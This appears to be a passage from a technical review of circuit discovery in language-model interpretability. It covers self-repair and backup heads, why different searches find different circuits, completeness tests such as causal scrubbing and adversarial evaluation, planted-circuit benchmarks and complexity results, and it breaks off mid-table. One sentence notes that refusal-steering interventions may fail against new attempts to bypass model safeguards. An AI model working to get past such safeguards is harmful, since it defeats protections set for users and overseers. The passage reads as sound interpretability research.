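In self-repair, later components compensate for an ablation by changing their output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it outside the IOI task when they ablated whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it recalled facts. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer, and late MLPs that normally lowered the top answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes made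 up for about 70% of the loss. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout, which Wang and colleagues had guessed was the cause of the backup name movers, cannot be the general explanation for self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single attention heads and ordinary text. They measured self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how much that logit drops when the head is ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens.

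Some of the compensation comes from normalisation. Ablating a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the model divides it by a smaller number and the remaining components contribute more to the logits. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure imprecise. Because this compensation comes from rescaling, it doesn't mean the circuit is missing a backup component.

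Other self-repair comes from components that normally oppose the ablated one. If an early component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the early component also removes the subtraction, and the total falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after ablating the IOI circuit's name movers to the two negative name movers.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. On their account, the compensating component doesn't switch on after the ablation, because it was already responding to the ablated component in the normal run. They vary the signal from an important component gradually, with a setting *λ* that is 1 for its normal value and −1 for its value on a prompt with the opposite answer. The contribution of a later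 component *r* is then roughly

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here own<sub>r</sub> is the part that does not depend on the signal, and *γ<sub>r</sub>* is a fixed slope. With own<sub>r</sub> = 0.4 and *γ<sub>r</sub>* = −0.5, for example, the contribution is −0.1 normally, 0.4 when *λ* = 0 and 0.9 when *λ* = −1. A researcher who saw only the first and last values might conclude that a backup had become active. If own<sub>r</sub> were 0.5, the normal contribution would be 0, so a search of the intact model would miss the component even though it was already responding to the signal.

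Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models that judged whether statements were true or false. Of the 81 neurons and other directions they examined, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the signal. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because they had chosen directions associated with words for truth or falsity. Lines fitted to the results at three settings predicted the results at two intermediate settings fairly well. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

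The evidence for a single explanation is still limited, since apart from IOI it comes from one task and one token position. If the explanation is right, though, it should be possible to tell from a model's weights which components will compensate. In all four models, the slope was steeper for components whose input weights were more aligned with the important component's output, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. Researchers might therefore be able to shortlist candidates before ablating anything.

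Self-repair does not always make a circuit inaccurate. Rushing and Nanda point out that circuit discovery only requires judging whether a component is important, and the most important ones may stand out even if ablation understates their effects. They also warn that components near the cutoff could be misclassified. Mueller adds that redundancy may be more common for some kinds of computation than for others, so a search that misses it could systematically miss certain kinds of features.

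### Looking for backups after removing the primary components

The most direct way to find a preempted component is to remove whatever preempts it. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, starts with a set *S* of known components and scores every other component *u* by

$$\text{effect of ablating } u \text{ with } S \text{ removed} - \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ with } S \text{ present}$$

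In the toy example with *S* = {*p*}, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 0.7. A component that has the same effect in both conditions scores 0, even if that effect is large.

On IOI, with the three name movers as *S*, this separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score from the intact model was 0.67, and measuring effects only after the removal gave 0.77. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that caused similar overall disruption, the score averaged 0.40. Finding the backups therefore depends on removing the right heads, not just on damaging the model.

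They then added the eight highest-scoring heads to a circuit without backups. Before the addition, removing the name movers reduced the logit difference by different amounts in the circuit and the full model, with a gap of 0.47. The added heads cut this gap to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the circuit that Wang and colleagues had documented. Selecting heads by their effect after the removal cut the gap further, to 0.18, but removing those heads reproduced the effect of removing the known backups less closely. A circuit can therefore match the model's response to one removal without containing the same mechanism.

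Results outside IOI were positive but weaker. In eleven of twelve tests covering four mechanisms, heads with higher scores tended to carry more of the repair, but the correlation averaged only 0.12 across all twelve. In eight other models, completing a circuit this way beat adding random heads in all eight, but beat adding the next most relevant induction heads in only five.

Conditional co-ablation also needs a good starting set. A researcher who already knows the name movers can remove them and see which components take over. With an OR gate, a search may have found neither component, so there is nothing to remove. Denoising is more useful for OR gates, while conditional co-ablation is better for backups that are inactive on both prompts.

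### Causes of causes

Mueller also describes an omission that does not require redundancy and arises because counterfactual dependence is not always transitive. In the example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved.

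Suppose component *A* in a network lowers the target by 1 directly but also activates *B*, which raises it by 1. Ablating *A* changes nothing overall, while ablating *B* lowers the target by 1. A search that keeps only components whose ablation changes the target will keep *B* and drop *A*, so the circuit won't show what activated *B*.

Mueller found a practical example in Marks and colleagues' feature circuit for how Pythia-70M continues a numbered list. The circuit included a layer-3 attention feature for succession, which promotes the next item in a sequence. This feature had no incoming edges, so the circuit did not explain how the model recognised the sequence. Mueller reran the method with the feature's activation as the target, instead of the difference between two output logits. In the new circuit, features for particular numbers led to features for lists of numbers, and then to features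 for increasing sequences.

He recommends including some of these local causes to understand how a model will generalise, though someone who only wants to edit or prune the model may not need them. Including every local cause would soon make a circuit unreadable, and some would reflect quirks of the data. The new circuit also contained features for numbers inside citations, probably because many of the example texts included them. More varied prompts would help filter these out.

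## Why different searches find different circuits

If two circuits share few edges but both perform a task well, the network may use both, in which case neither is complete on its own. But a circuit can also perform well because the test is too easy, and two circuits can differ because the search picked some edges by chance. Whether combining the circuits would give a more complete one depends on which explanation is correct.

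### Measuring overlap

Most studies compare two circuits with the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 1,000 edges that share 500 have 1,500 distinct edges between them, so they score 500/1,500, or 0.33. Larger circuits score higher by chance. Two random circuits would score about 0.015 if each kept 3% of a model's edges, and about 0.18 if each kept 30%. The index also counts every edge equally, regardless of how much the task depends on it.

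Some studies instead count the edges common to many circuits, which is a much stricter measure. If a search selects an edge in 80% of runs, the chance that it appears in every one of 20 independent runs is 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 1%.

### Searching for circuits that share few edges

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied logic gates) deliberately looked for circuits with little overlap. They used DiscoGP, which zeroes the edges outside the circuit. After finding one circuit *R*, they searched again with an extra penalty for reusing its edges:

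$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

As before, *E* is the set of all edges, and *σ(l<sub>e</sub>)* is close to 1 when the search is likely to keep edge *e*.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced circuit A with 1,158 edges and circuit B with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the other name on every test prompt, yet they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges. That is about twice the roughly 46 edges that random circuits of the same sizes would share, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance.

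They found similar pairs on a Python documentation task and seven sets of grammar tests. They also checked whether other discovery methods find different circuits when only an arbitrary detail of the search changes.

| Search | What changed between runs | Overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP with the penalty, nine tasks | Penalty on the first circuit's edges | 4–11% | 91–100% |
| DiscoGP without the penalty, nine tasks | Random seed | 19–26% | 97–100% |
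| Edge Pruning on IOI, trained on the right answer | Random seed | 6% for the least similar pair | 99% |
| Edge Pruning on IOI, trained on the model's full predictions | Random seed | 34% for the least similar pair | 97% |
| ACDC on IOI | Order of testing heads within a layer | 29% of all selected edges appeared in every run | 91% |

EAP has no random seed, but changing only the names in the IOI prompts changed its circuits too.

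Chen and colleagues then ran the penalised search 20 times on IOI. The circuits averaged about 930 edges and were 99.6% accurate, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. The 20 circuits together used 7,382 edges, about 23% of the graph. Twenty random circuits of this size would together use about 14,300, so the searches repeatedly selected from a limited pool of edges.

The same paper offers a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output on each prompt. A graph of 32,000 edges contains more than 10<sup>1,900</sup> possible circuits of 1,000 edges. If we record the output on 100 prompts and round each output to one of 100 values, there are only 10<sup>200</sup> possible results, which means that many circuits must give nearly the same output on every prompt. This guarantees that some circuits agree with each other, but their agreement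 with the full model is a separate assumption in the proof.

### What the shared edges can do

In Chen and colleagues' IOI results, the 20 circuits had few edges in common, but the 11 edges that all of them shared were over 90% accurate on their own. This makes it hard to accept, for IOI, their conclusion that a task has no small, essential core.

The search for a smaller core found a three-edge circuit that was 86.7% accurate. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 10.7 (which determines what information the head copies, not where it attends), and then to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally lowers the logit of the name it attends to. In this circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it probably attends equally to every word. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit of "John"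 more, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. If this explanation is right, the circuit solves the task with a shortcut, and its accuracy is weak evidence of how the full model chooses the name.

Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%, worse than guessing. This is puzzling because the edges form a single chain, and removing any one already breaks it. When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using all three, it found no circuit for IOI with more than 80% accuracy, but it found small working circuits for each of the two possible name orders.

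They also argue that the low-overlap circuits are active whenever the model does the task, unlike backup heads, which take over after an ablation. If circuit B were a fully separate route, the model should still succeed without circuit A. But removing circuit A left the model only 46% accurate, although it still had 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the thousands of other edges interfere when circuit A is missing. Removing only the 1,062 edges that belong to A but not B would help distinguish these explanations.

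The two circuits' components overlap much more than their edges do, with a score of 64%. But each circuit uses around 70% of all components, so we would expect a score of about 54% by chance.

### Circuits that differ but behave alike

Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges also compute different things. In their main copying task, the model sees "A B C D … A B C" and should predict D. The rule is the same for any words, so they changed only how common the words were in the model's training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control, and ran ACDC three times for each condition on fresh prompts. They did this for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

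Circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. Circuits from the same band overlapped only slightly more, at 0.80 and 0.39. Most of the variation therefore appeared even between searches on the same kind of prompt.

The circuits' behaviour was much more consistent. In the largest model, a circuit was on average 88% accurate on the condition it came from and 86% accurate on the others. When Makou and colleagues added edges specific to one band to the edges common to all conditions, between 81% and 97% of the gain in accuracy carried over to the other conditions.

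In another test, they copied the residual stream at the last word of one prompt into a run on a different prompt. In the four larger models, the output followed the first prompt at least 94% of the time, with almost no difference between pairs of prompts from the same band and pairs from different bands. This test acts on the full model, so it doesn't depend on which edges ACDC selected.

To check that their methods could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules: copy an answer from the prompt when given one cue, and use a memorised table when given another. In six models, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different parts of the network. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly between runs. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, and a circuit for one rule was only 58% accurate on the other, where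 guessing between the two answers would give 50%.

The copying circuits also show that different runs can share a core even if very few edges appear in every run, so a strict intersection can mislead. In the largest model, edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in each of the four larger models. The same majority rule recovered nearly all of the accuracy on a subject-verb agreement task.

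"One mechanism" still slightly overstates how uniform the largest model is. Its circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on common words, but its circuits from the two more common bands were only 72% accurate on rarer words. The circuits from common words were smaller and seem to have omitted something necessary for rarer words. This pattern did not appear consistently in subject-verb agreement, so it may be specific to the copying task. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for all token positions at once, so the circuits could hide differences in where the model uses the same edge.

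### Variation between examples and tasks

Each circuit discussed so far covers a whole set of prompts. Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the 10% of components with the highest scores. For each task, they then built one circuit from the components that appeared in at least half of the single-prompt circuits. Their six tasks included addition, IOI and school science questions, and their five main models had about 2 to 4 billion parameters.

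When EAP-IG was applied to attention heads and whole MLPs, the task circuit covered a median of 89% of each prompt's own circuit. For individual neurons, the median was only 4%. However, the circuits of heads and MLPs were not specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did, compared with a difference of 29 points for neurons.

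The circuits depended more on the scoring method than on the task. EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLPs for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, whereas the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. A high overlap may therefore reflect the kind of component a method tends to select, rather than a mechanism particular to the task.

To test whether learned features give circuits that are both consistent and specific, Li and Subramani repeated the EAP-IG experiment on Gemma-2-2B with 425,984 SAE features, 16,384 for each of the model's 26 layers.

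| Unit | Share of each prompt's circuit that the task circuit covers | Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 91–100% | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

The last column is the average difference as a percentage of the model's original accuracy. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits (226 units on average, compared with 2,242) but only slightly more consistent. Most of the gain came from addition, where coverage rose from 4% to 41%. Dictionaries four times larger did not improve consistency on the three tasks tested. The researchers kept the SAE errors at their original values throughout, so ablating features did not remove information carried by the errors.

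The IOI result shows that a task circuit can omit the most important features. Removing the 256 features that appeared in at least half of the individual circuits left the model 100% accurate. Removing each prompt's own highest-scoring features reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. Using more prompts would better estimate which features are common, but keeping only the common ones would still discard the features that select the name.

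### Separating noise from real alternatives

Searches also find different circuits because each uses a limited number of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate made from a sample. They measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP's approximate scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the two are equal, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, which is enough to move an edge across a cutoff if its true score is close to it.

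Méloux and colleagues measured the effect on whole circuits by bootstrapping, which meant rerunning the search on 100 datasets drawn with repeats from the original prompts. The average overlap between the circuits was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. It was 0.79 with freshly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. The bootstrap figure may be lower partly because the data are less varied, since a resample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts on average. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

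They also kept the data fixed and changed the search settings. On IOI in an instruction-tuned Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, two versions of the search found circuits of nine and six edges with only one edge in common. Each circuit's output differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts. For the bootstrap circuits, the average was 44%. These results show that the searches are unreliable, but are weak evidence that the models contain several good circuits.

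Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, which means that more than one explanation would fit even unlimited data. Unstable results are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, because the searches might find the same circuit if they had more data or better scores.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), whose earlier paper Makou and colleagues summarise, found stronger evidence. They studied networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. Sampling noise cannot explain this result because the search was exhaustive, but a stricter criterion for validity might rule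 out some of the explanations.

### Should we combine the circuits?

The union of the circuits keeps every edge that appears in at least one of them. If the network is redundant, the union should be more complete than either circuit alone. In the earlier example of *y* = min(1, *a* + *b*), one search may find only *a* and another only *b*, while the union contains both. The union should also match the full model better in knockout tests, where removing one circuit should leave the behaviour intact and removing the union should eliminate it. OR gates and backup heads are evidence that GPT-2 small has some redundancy of this kind, but the 46% accuracy without circuit A counts against two fully separate routes for IOI.

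If the test is too weak, the union will mostly contain different ways of passing it. Each circuit may work only because everything else is switched off, so the union could perform worse than its parts. Fewer circuits should also pass a stricter test. The Edge Pruning results fit this, since the lowest overlap on IOI rose from 6% to 34% when the circuits had to match all of the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, that matching every prediction forces the search to keep edges unrelated to the task.

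If the main problem is noise, the union will recover missed edges but also accumulate false ones. Suppose a model has one true circuit of 500 edges and 30,000 irrelevant edges. Each search finds a true edge 80% of the time and wrongly includes an irrelevant edge 0.5% of the time. If these errors are independent, 20 searches would give:

| Rule | True edges kept | False edges kept |
|---|---|---|
| In all 20 circuits | About 6 | 0 |
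| In more than half | About 499 | About 0 |
| In at least one (the union) | 500 | About 2,860 |

A tiny intersection and a large union are therefore possible even when there is only one circuit. But independent errors at these rates would not fully explain the IOI results. They would produce an average overlap of 0.41 between two circuits, whereas DiscoGP runs that differed only in random seed found circuits that overlapped by about 0.19.

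Makou and colleagues say their results directly support two explanations, that searches are unstable and that several valid minimal circuits exist. They say the model may also contain independent pathways, but that showing this would require ablating several circuits. They recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them select. Combining their three runs raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, but they describe the combination as a majority vote in one place and a union in another, so we can't tell from this figure which is better.

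A majority vote also works poorly when the network is redundant. If five edges are interchangeable and each search picks one at random, each edge will appear in about 20% of the circuits, and the vote will usually reject all five. The union of the circuits would keep them, along with any false edges that appear just as often. Comparing the circuits could help distinguish interchangeable edges from false ones, because interchangeable edges should replace one another from run to run and rarely appear together, while independent errors would show no such pattern.

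## Tests of whether a circuit is complete

Two circuits with no components in common can both pass the full knockout test. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a toy network small enough to check this by hand. It has two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each either 0 or 1, and six components:

$$v_1 = x_2 \qquad v_2 = v_3 = x_1 \qquad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2 \qquad v_6 = 0$$

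The network combines all six components by XOR (⊕), which returns 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Identical components cancel, so the output is always *x*<sub>2</sub>.

Component *v*<sub>1</sub> produces this output alone. So do *v*<sub>2</sub> and *v*<sub>4</sub> together, because *x*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ (*x*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *x*<sub>2</sub>) = *x*<sub>2</sub>. If we remove either circuit by setting its components to 0, the network outputs 0 on every input, just as it would with everything removed. Both circuits therefore have perfect faithfulness and removal scores. Removing only *v*<sub>2</sub> changes the output of both the two-component circuit and the full network to *x*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *x*<sub>2</sub>. The two outputs also match when we remove any other subset of the circuit's components. Interference of this kind might explain why GPT-2 small did badly on IOI without one of the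 two low-overlap circuits, even though most of the other circuit remained.

Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the evidence can't distinguish. A stronger test leaves fewer candidate circuits in the class. The tests below are in rough order of strength, though some of the weaker ones detect omissions that stronger ones miss.

### Comparing a circuit with chance

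Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues published a set of statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model on many prompts. If the two are equally good, each should score higher about half the time. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's performance still varies with the full model's. If it does, the remaining network still carries some of the behaviour. The minimality test pads the circuit with random paths and checks whether removing one of the original edges does more damage than removing a random edge from the padded circuit.

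They also compared circuits with random ones, because almost any large set of components can do part of a task, and removing almost any large set does some harm. Of the six published circuits they examined, those hard-coded into synthetic transformers met the strict criteria, while those found in trained models met them to varying degrees.

Passing the equivalence or independence test means little if the sample is small, because both tests assume that the circuit is good unless there is enough evidence against it. Suppose a circuit beats the model on 60% of prompts. A simple test at the 5% level would detect the difference about 13% of the time with 20 prompts, and 79% of the time with 200. The equivalence and independence tests also treat the circuit as a single unit, so they can miss a backup for one of its parts. Newer statistical methods still have this limit. Li and Subramani use random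 removals to test whether a circuit matters more than expected by chance, and Méloux and colleagues use resampling to test whether a search would find the same circuit again.

### Perturbing the features in a graph

Researchers can test an attribution graph by changing a feature in the original model and comparing the result with the graph's prediction. Ameisen and colleagues reported a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.72 between graph influence and ablation effects. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, this implies that the graph would put about three out of four pairs of effects in the right order.

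Their other check applied the same perturbation to the original and local replacement models and compared whole activations. The cosine similarity was about 0.8 one layer later, and the errors compounded over later layers. Cosine similarity measures only direction, so a predicted change half the size of the real one could still score 1.

The correlation test covers only features in the graph. Comparing whole activations can also show that something is missing, because the original model's response includes the effects of parts that the graph leaves out. But the comparison doesn't identify those parts, and it can't detect a backup that responds only to a different perturbation.

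### Sampled and greedy knockouts

Knockout tests remove parts of the circuit from both the circuit and the full model, so they can detect backups. How much they can rule out depends on which subsets the researcher tries. If a fraction *q* of all subsets would expose a large gap, the chance that *n* random subsets all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If 26% of all subsets had a large gap, there would still be a 5% chance that none of ten random subsets had one. Ten clean results therefore can't rule out large gaps in about a quarter of all subsets, or 17 million subsets for the 26-head IOI circuit. Three hundred clean results would lower that limit to 1%, or about 670,000 subsets. This explains how Wang and colleagues' random subsets could look reassuring while their greedy search found a gap of 87%.

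A greedy search can miss the worst case. Suppose three components are interchangeable, and the circuit contains only two of them, *a* and *b*. Removing either one leaves both the circuit and the model working, so the gap is 0. Removing both breaks the circuit but not the model. The search removes one component at a time, and neither *a* nor *b* creates a gap when removed alone, so it may stop or try other components instead.

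Researchers can test every combination of heads if they choose a small set in advance. Ten heads, for example, have only 1,023 nonempty subsets. Researchers can also test every combination of whole classes of heads. The seven classes in the IOI circuit have 127 nonempty combinations, but Wang and colleagues removed only one class at a time. Testing whole classes would still miss gaps that appear only when researchers remove some of the heads from several classes, as in the subsets Wang and colleagues found with a greedy search.

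### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests claims about what a circuit's components compute as well as which components belong to it. Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced it in 2022. The researcher states a hypothesis about which activations matter and what information each one carries. The method then replaces every activation with one from another input wherever the hypothesis implies that the replacement should make no difference.

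1. For an activation that the hypothesis calls irrelevant, take its value on a random input.
2. For an activation that matters, take its value on an input that agrees with the original about the information the activation is supposed to carry.
3. Apply the same rule to the components that feed into it, working back towards the input.
4. Compare the model's average performance with and without the replacements.

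For example, suppose the hypothesis is that the S-inhibition heads carry only the identity of the repeated name. Their output on the sentence about Mary and John should then be interchangeable with their output on any sentence that repeats "John". If swapping the outputs lowers performance, the heads carry something else that the model uses. An ordinary removal test would not reveal this, because it keeps or discards a head's entire output.

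Scrubbing can also detect redundant components that noising misses. Suppose *y* = min(1, *a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are both 1 on half of the inputs and both 0 on the rest, and the hypothesis includes only *a*. When *a* is 0, resampling sets *b* to 1 half the time, which makes the output wrong, so the scrubbed model fails on 25% of inputs. Noising alone would start with *a* at 1, where changing *b* has no effect on the output, and would find no error. Scrubbing a varied dataset tests both directions, much like combining noising and denoising.

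The result also depends on how a researcher resamples the irrelevant activations. Suppose we hypothesize that only *v*<sub>1</sub> matters in the XOR network. If we take the other five values from the same random input, they still cancel and the hypothesis passes. If we draw each one from a different random input, *v*<sub>2</sub> and *v*<sub>3</sub> may no longer match, and the output is sometimes wrong. With separate draws, the smallest circuit that passes contains *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>5</sub>, which are all the components that vary. Whether components that always cancel should count as part of the mechanism is debatable, but drawing the values separately detects them.

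Passing causal scrubbing does not prove a hypothesis. A preempted backup that is 0 on every input in the dataset will still be 0 after resampling, so scrubbing can't detect it. The final comparison also averages over prompts, so those on which the replacements help can cancel out those on which they hurt. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues used a stricter test for pieces of weight matrices, searching for the combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage.

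### Searching for inputs on which the circuit fails

We can also fix the circuit and search for the prompts on which it differs most from the model. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested published circuits for IOI, greater-than and Python documentation this way. It used resampling to disable everything outside each circuit, measured the KL divergence from the full model on each input, and examined the worst cases. The IOI and documentation circuits differed substantially from the model even on some ordinary inputs from their own tasks.

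Searching for the prompts on which a circuit differs most from the full model is a stronger test than averaging over prompts, because a circuit that omits something the model needs for only one prompt in a hundred can still have a good average. The worst prompts may also have something in common that suggests what is missing. But the search covers only the inputs that the researcher supplies or generates. It also tests faithfulness and can miss redundant routes, so a circuit that includes only one of two identical routes can pass on every input.

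Joshi and colleagues make a related point about refusal. If changing an activation makes a model refuse the harmful requests in a test set, that is evidence of what the intervention does under those conditions. It doesn't establish that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

### Networks with planted circuits

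In an ordinary trained model, nobody has a list of the components that a complete circuit should contain. Researchers can get such a list by building the network themselves. Tracr, which researchers at DeepMind released in 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. Each step of the program corresponds to known components, so researchers can identify exactly which ones a discovery method misses.

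Tracr's weights look unlike those of trained models. Its networks store separate variables in separate directions, which avoids the superposition that makes real models hard to read. InterpBench (2024) makes the weights more realistic by training a transformer to implement a known circuit. The researchers swap activations between inputs and train the transformer to respond as the intended program would. They also penalise any change in the output when they swap activations outside the circuit.

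Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on planted circuits from InterpBench in June 2026. Their main measure, the structural Hamming distance, penalizes missing and spurious edges equally, but only missing edges make a circuit incomplete. On the synthetic networks, both CircuitLasso and EAP-IG missed more than half of the true edges.

If a method fails on such a simple network, that is good evidence of a problem, but a method that succeeds may still not work on trained models. InterpBench's training discourages components outside the circuit from affecting the output, so its models are less likely to contain the backups that are hardest to find. In most of the compiled transformers that Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined, components barely interacted. A harder benchmark could include a second route, or a backup that becomes active only after an ablation, and measure how often each method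 finds it.

### How hard the exact problem is

No efficient method is known for checking every possible circuit, and there are good reasons to think none exists. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this problem for multilayer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a component and setting removed neurons to zero.

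The basic problem is to find a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one given input. Checking a proposed circuit is easy because we only need to run it once. Finding one is NP-complete, so a method that did it in time polynomial in the size of the network could be used to solve every other problem in NP in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, an assumption written as P ≠ NP.

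The problem is harder if the circuit must match the network on every input, because even checking a proposed circuit can require considering a huge number of inputs. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this version is among the hardest problems in a higher complexity class, Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>. They argue that the difference helps explain why circuits that look faithful on a dataset can fail on other inputs.

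Several of their other problems correspond closely to completeness:

- **Necessary circuits.** A necessary circuit shares at least one neuron with every circuit that can produce the behaviour, so removing it disables all of them, including the redundant ones. Finding a small one is NP-hard even for a single input.
- **Robustness.** Checking that no removal of up to *k* neurons from a given set changes the output is coNP-complete, and so also intractable if P ≠ NP. For one input, it becomes manageable if the set is small, as with the ten suspect heads.
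- **Counting.** Counting the circuits that reproduce the output is #P-complete, so there is probably no efficient general way to tell whether a network has one explanation or thousands.

It is much easier to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which only has to contain one component whose removal breaks it. We can do this by putting the components in order and using binary search to locate a point where removing one more component causes a failure. This would take about 15 tests for GPT-2 small's graph of about 32,000 edges, but identifying one essential component doesn't show what the circuit has left out. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding this kind of circuit, which could explain why its results are often useful but not minimal.

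These are worst-case results, so trained networks might have some structure that makes the problems easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. The results also apply to the search for circuits of neurons in transformers, because transformers contain multilayer perceptrons.

### Which assumptions still hold

A hardness result is only as secure as the unproved assumption it depends on. One well-known assumption is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which *An Isomorphism between Subexponential and Parameterized Complexity Theory* defines as the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with *n* variables in time 2<sup>*o*(*n*)</sup>, where *o*(*n*) grows more slowly than *n*. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a certain type of logical formula. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*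 (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in October 2026 that one of their AI models had disproved the hypothesis. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, a machine check of OpenAI's proof in the proof language Lean confirmed a slightly weaker time bound than the paper gives, but still enough to refute the hypothesis. The new algorithm takes more than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open.

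Adolfi and colleagues assumed P ≠ NP and, for some results, FPT ≠ W[1], rather than the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The second assumption concerns problems with a parameter that we can keep small, such as the network's depth. A problem is in FPT if it has an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network, even if it grows very fast with the parameter. If FPT ≠ W[1], W[1]-hard problems have no such algorithm.

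| Problem | Result | Assumption behind its intractability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a small circuit that works on one input | NP-complete | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Find a small circuit that works on every input | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Check robustness to removals on one input | coNP-complete | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Find a small circuit efficiently when depth or another parameter is small | W[1]-hard | FPT ≠ W[1] | Open, but with less support |

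The last assumption, that FPT ≠ W[1], has less support without the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies it. The assumption may still be true, but we should be less confident that shallow networks are as hard to analyse as these results suggest, though nobody has found an efficient method for analysing them.

The new 3-SAT algorithm does not necessarily make circuits easier to find. Researchers can translate the one-input problem into a logical formula, but the formula may have many more variables than the network has neurons. If *n* neurons became *n*² variables, for example, an algorithm that is subexponential in the number of variables could still take exponential time in *n*.

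### Circuits with proofs

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses neural network verification to prove that a circuit matches a network throughout a continuous region of inputs, not just on a sample. The researchers join the network and a copy of the circuit into one network, so that both receive the same input. A verifier then calculates bounds on the difference between their outputs that hold for every input in the region. The circuit passes if the bounds show that this difference can't exceed a chosen tolerance.

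One study compared two versions of a greedy search on image models. The first version checked each removal on three sample images, and the second required a proof covering all small changes to those images. The study then tested both sets of circuits over the full range of those small changes.

| Network's task | Components in the network | Circuit size, sampled → proved | Sampled circuits that passed everywhere | Average search time with proofs |
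|---|---|---|---|---|
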